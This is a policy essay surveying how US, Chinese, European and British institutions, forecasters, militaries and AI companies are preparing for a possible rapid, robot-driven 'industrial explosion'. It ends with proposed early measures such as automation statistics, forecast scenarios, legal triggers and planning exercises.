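The United States had no national robotics strategy in April 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Robots Made in America* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. The paper lists five questions for the hearing, all about research, innovation and American leadership. None is about how fast robot production could grow or who would control it.

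The US National Science Foundation pays for basic research, and a Pentagon-funded institute lets manufacturers try out robots before they buy any. In March the Commerce Department brought together 100 people from more than 60 organisations to discuss AI and robotics. In his opening statement at the *Robots Made in America* hearing, Chairman Jay Obernolte said that AI could "unleash a robotics renaissance".

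The industry also wants a strategy, but mainly so that more robots are made and used in America. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) reports that researchers and companies were still asking for one in September. Marcus reported in *Trump team pushing for more robot development* that an executive order on robotics was possible in 2026, but none appears to have been issued by early December.

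Several members of Congress have proposed a commission on robotics. In February, the Office of Congresswoman Jennifer McClellan (2026) announced a House bill that would create a temporary commission of 18 experts to assess American competitiveness in robotics. Four senators introduced their own version in June, the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the commerce committee.

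An amendment that Obernolte offered to the annual defence bill in June comes closer to preparation. It would create a 12-member National Security Commission on Robotics. Under the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the commission would mostly study how to keep an American lead. But its members would also have to consider two other topics: whether military robots could escalate conflicts, and "appropriate mechanisms for managing robotics" in national security. They could choose to study an industrial explosion under the second topic.

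The amendment would give the commission $2 million. The Pentagon has requested $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027, nearly 27,000 times as much.

The commission would start work 30 days after the bill became law and deliver its final report 18 months later. If the first doubling took 4.3 years, as in one of Binder's cases, industry would grow by about 29 percent in those 19 months. If industry doubled every year, it would triple in that time. An ordinary study commission could therefore keep up with an industrial explosion only if it started before or during the first doubling.

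The United States has made the most progress on legal authority, but only over imports. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of banned equipment. This bars new models of humanoids, four-legged robots and other mobile ground robots from the American market, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). The commission acted one day after receiving a security finding from a group convened by the White House.

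In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) invited public comments. Its questions included whether foreigners could turn the machines into weapons and what part robotics would play in future military production, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Initiates Section 232 Investigation of Imports of Robotics* (2025).

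In October 2026, President Trump declared robot imports a threat to national security and ordered trade talks (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). Officials have 180 days to report back, after which he could impose tariffs or quotas. By then, almost 20 months will have passed since the investigation began. Trump had already put tariffs on drones in August (ABC News, 2026, *Trump signs proclamations imposing new drone tariffs*).

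None of these powers applies to an American company that builds a million robots at home. They might speed up construction, because blocking imports makes new American factories more profitable. Stan reports that the options in October's proclamation include a programme to encourage investment in domestic production.

The trade investigation included a question about future demand for robots, which could at least have improved the statistics. But CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics* notes that the standard definition of a robot excludes drones and autonomous cars. A count using that definition would miss many of the machines in an automated economy.

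### China

China's plan for robotics is aimed at growth. The House Science Committee notes that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 names robotics as a "strategic emerging industry" and that the state will share some of the risk with investors. About 140 Chinese companies were developing humanoid robots. In 2023, the industry ministry set goals of mass-producing humanoids by 2025 and securing their supply chain by 2027.

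In November 2025 China's national planning agency warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots, because more than 150 companies were making them and many of the products were alike. It worried that companies would waste money on robots nobody wanted. But in an industrial explosion nearly every new factory would pay for itself quickly, so an agency watching for unprofitable investment would see no problem.

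China's steel policy is a better precedent. For years, a company that wanted to build a new steel mill had to close at least as much old capacity. This rule came close to capping the industry's total capacity, and it applied to the mills themselves rather than to their pollution. The government wanted to reduce a glut of steel, but the same kind of rule could limit robot factories.

Enforcement was difficult, however, and in 2024 the industry ministry suspended new approvals under the scheme, partly because of poor supervision. Steel mills are large, few and slow to build, so a similar rule would probably be harder to enforce on thousands of small factories that robots could build in months.

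### Europe and Britain

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) is the main review of Western policy on AI-controlled robots. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world. The review sorts risks into physical, informational, economic and social categories and compares them with policies in the United States, the EU and Britain. It mostly leaves out military uses and does not cover China.

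Perlo and colleagues found an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of AI-driven robots. Existing tests suit machines that behave the same way after they leave the factory, but a robot that keeps learning may change how it behaves. The EU's AI Act and machinery rules also overlap, which leaves manufacturers with confusing requirements. Their review recommends compulsory testing and certification, clearer liability, and plans for large economic effects.

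Most of these gaps concern the safety of each robot. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has the same focus and requires independent checks on some safety systems that learn. Regulators could certify every robot in a factory complex that doubled each year without ever having a reason to ask about its growth.

The economic part of the review is more relevant. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots could replace most physical labour and concentrate wealth and power in their owners' hands. They also mention robots that help design better robots, which is part of how an industrial explosion would accelerate. But they do not estimate how fast this could happen, and the speed determines whether ordinary lawmaking could keep up.

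The British government also promotes the use of robots. Its 2025 industrial strategy promised £40 million for centres that help companies adopt them.

### Economic forecasters

Binder complains that, with few exceptions, economists have declined to ask what would happen if AI could do all human work. Official forecasters have a partial excuse, because their job is to publish a central estimate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws for the US Congress, expects growth of roughly 2 percent a year over the next decade. A small chance of 100 percent growth would barely change that estimate, and lawmakers could not use a budget forecast that averaged the two rates.

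In some of its long-term projections, the CBO includes alternative scenarios that vary productivity growth by half a percentage point in each direction. It could add a scenario with yearly doublings without changing its central forecast. It has good reason to, since income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages.

In 2025 economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the most affected large economies. That would be a big change by the standards of recent decades, but an economy that doubles every year grows by 100 percent, over 75 times as much.

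The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s AI Preparedness Index rates 174 economies on their digital networks, skills, capacity for innovation and regulation, so it mostly measures how ready a country is to adopt AI. A country could rank first without having a plan for what to do if its factories multiplied. In 2023 the IMF's magazine also published scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek, including one in which artificial general intelligence arrives within five years and wages collapse.

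### Armed forces

Defence ministries have the most experience with planning and practice. They study rival countries' industries, keep lists of scarce materials and run exercises. But their recent industrial plans deal with shortages in today's economy. Britain's 2025 defence review, for example, called for at least six new munitions and explosives factories.

The Pentagon is spending heavily on the machines themselves. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026 and wants four times as much for 2027, according to Robohub. A defence bill that the House passed in July would have the Pentagon start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026).

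Neither buying robots nor banning a rival's robots shows whether an army could respond to a rival whose factories doubled every year, though both might be sensible. Planners would need to know how soon they would notice the growth, which civilian plants they would watch, and what they would do before the rival converted any of those plants to military production. Some planners may have studied these questions in classified work.

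### AI companies and proposals to slow AI

AI companies have written more about jobs and taxes than about factories. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of possible responses to AI's economic effects, sorted by how severe the effects might be. For the most severe case, the list included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. These would spread ownership, but a fund that held only AI companies would miss most of the gains if those gains went to manufacturers.

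OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, also from 2025, proposed special zones where governments would speed up permits for AI infrastructure. The proposal promotes AI infrastructure, and it could hasten the competition between zones that makes industrial growth hard to control.

The best-known proposals of 2026 would slow AI development itself. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

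These proposals cover the training of AI, not what companies build with it. They could delay an industrial explosion by delaying the AI it needs, which would give governments more time. But they would do little to slow growth once a capable enough model was already running factories. During a 90-day pause in AI development, an industry that doubled every year would still grow by 19 percent.

### The researchers

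The research effort is tiny. The main growth estimates come from Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought and from Binder at Coefficient Giving, who had early help from Constantin Arnscheidt. Denain and Rivière studied robot production for Epoch AI. Six others (MacAskill, Moorhouse, Shulman, Drexler, Trammell and Patel) have written about closely related questions, bringing the total to 12 people.

This count is rough. It leaves out people who helped but aren't named on a paper, and it overstates the effort because few of the people counted work on the subject full time. Binder, for example, is on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, according to Forethought.

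In a January 2026 podcast, Forethought asked why the industrial explosion gets about 1 percent of the attention that the intelligence explosion does. The figure is an impression, but the gap is plainly large. One reason may be that AI researchers understand software better than manufacturing. Another is that people who expect an intelligence explosion to come first may assume its outcome will determine everything else.

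Fear of ridicule could also discourage institutions from preparing. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker predicts that economists will call the participants "insane" for discussing growth of 10 percent a year. In Empiricrafting's *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, two economists were just as surprised by GATE, an Epoch AI growth model whose default scenario had the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027. Growth was still close to normal in mid-2026, so that scenario looks much too early. When predicted growth doesn't arrive on time, governments can more easily dismiss the whole subject, even though the models of how factories multiply do not depend on those dates.

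So few people work on this that most policy questions have had one serious study or none. Economists have studied inequality in detail, but there are no comparable studies of how to write an annual cap on factories or what inspectors would need to see inside an automated plant.

### Starting now or waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that there is little point in working on a problem now if advanced AI will soon be able to solve it better than people can. Their example is searching for new drugs by hand just before AI transforms the search. But waiting is a mistake if the problem arrives before the AI that could help, if the chance to solve it passes early, or if the solution takes years to put in place.

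Applied to the questions an industrial explosion raises, the test gives roughly these results.

| Question | Can it wait? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on human labour in factories | No | A trend is visible only with several years of data |
| Public stakes in factories | No | Private owners gain more power with each doubling |
| Treaties on industry and space | No | Countries agree more easily before they know who will lead |
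| Carbon limits | No | Warming could pass 1.5°C during the first doubling |
| Detailed permit rules | Mostly | AI could help to draft them, and officials can revise them |
| Limits on waste heat | Mostly | Heat becomes a serious problem only after about six doublings |
| Rules for nanotechnology | Mostly | It would probably arrive late |

The case for waiting starts with the slow first doubling, which could take four to five years. If officials needed a year to notice the problem, two years to study it and two more to pass a law, they would finish at about the end of that doubling. The second doubling would then take about two more years. This schedule is tight but possible for a national law.

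The time available is much less likely to be enough for a treaty. Countries spent nine years negotiating the Law of the Sea, finishing in 1982, and it took effect only in 1994. The Antarctic Treaty was much quicker, partly because nobody had mines or factories there to protect. Twelve countries settled the text in 1959 at a conference of less than two months, after more than a year of preliminary talks.

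MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why agreements can be easier to reach early. A country with a 20 percent chance of ending up with everything may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent, but once it knows it has won, it has no reason to share. The United States leads in AI and space launch while China leads in steel and robots, and nobody knows which lead will matter most. Both therefore have something to gain today from a deal that one of them may later refuse.

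Another reason to wait is that advanced AI could draft laws, predict their side effects and find compromises that human negotiators would miss. But even a government that planned to rely on AI would have to start preparing early, because it takes time to give officials access and to arrange advice from an AI whose developer does not profit from the factories. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public.

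The best reason to be cautious about regulating early is that the rules may be bad. In 1865 Britain limited steam-powered road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament later relaxed the flag rule but kept the low speed limits until 1896. A government that regulated humanoid robots today could make a similar mistake, since simpler machines may end up doing most of the work. Established companies might also shape early rules to keep out competitors.

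This argument applies to detailed rules about particular machines. It is much weaker against collecting data or taking a small public stake, which a government could easily reverse. Lawmakers could also make early rules expire after a few years unless they voted to keep them.

Cheap preparation is easy to justify even though an industrial explosion may never happen, which is the remaining reason to wait. Suppose better statistics cost $20 million a year for ten years, and there is a 1 percent chance of an industrial explosion in that time. The $200 million would break even if the data improved the outcome of an explosion by $20 billion, less than a tenth of a percent of annual American economic output. Costly measures, such as limiting profitable factories today, would need a much higher probability to be justified.

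### Steps that make sense either way

Four steps would be useful whether governments act now or wait, and none requires them to believe that an industrial explosion is likely.

The most urgent step is to measure human labour across supply chains. The Census Bureau's next five-yearly survey of American businesses covers 2027, and companies will probably answer it in early 2028. If the bureau does not add questions about automation before then, its next chance will be the survey for 2032. The detailed input-output tables for 2017 did not come out until 2023, so governments would also need a smaller yearly survey of the companies that make robots, machine tools and their parts.

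Official forecasters could also publish a scenario in which industry doubles every year. The CBO could estimate the effect on tax revenue, and the IMF could examine which countries would gain or lose. Independent estimates would be especially valuable because the existing ones come from people who read each other's drafts. If official economists found a mistake in Binder's calculations, governments could stop worrying sooner.

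Lawyers could list the powers that each government already has over factories, land, electricity and exports, and who can use them. Lawmakers could then decide in advance what would trigger stronger powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger for the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. For industry, the trigger could be that making a machine tool takes half as many human hours as before. Without an agreed trigger, each year's change might look too small to justify a response.

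Finally, governments could hold an exercise in which officials from the treasury, the permit agencies, the grid and the armed forces get invented statistics for one year at a time, starting with a jump in machine-tool orders. They would decide what to do before seeing the next year's figures. A few dozen people could do this in a week, and they would learn how many doublings passed before anyone with the authority to act did so.
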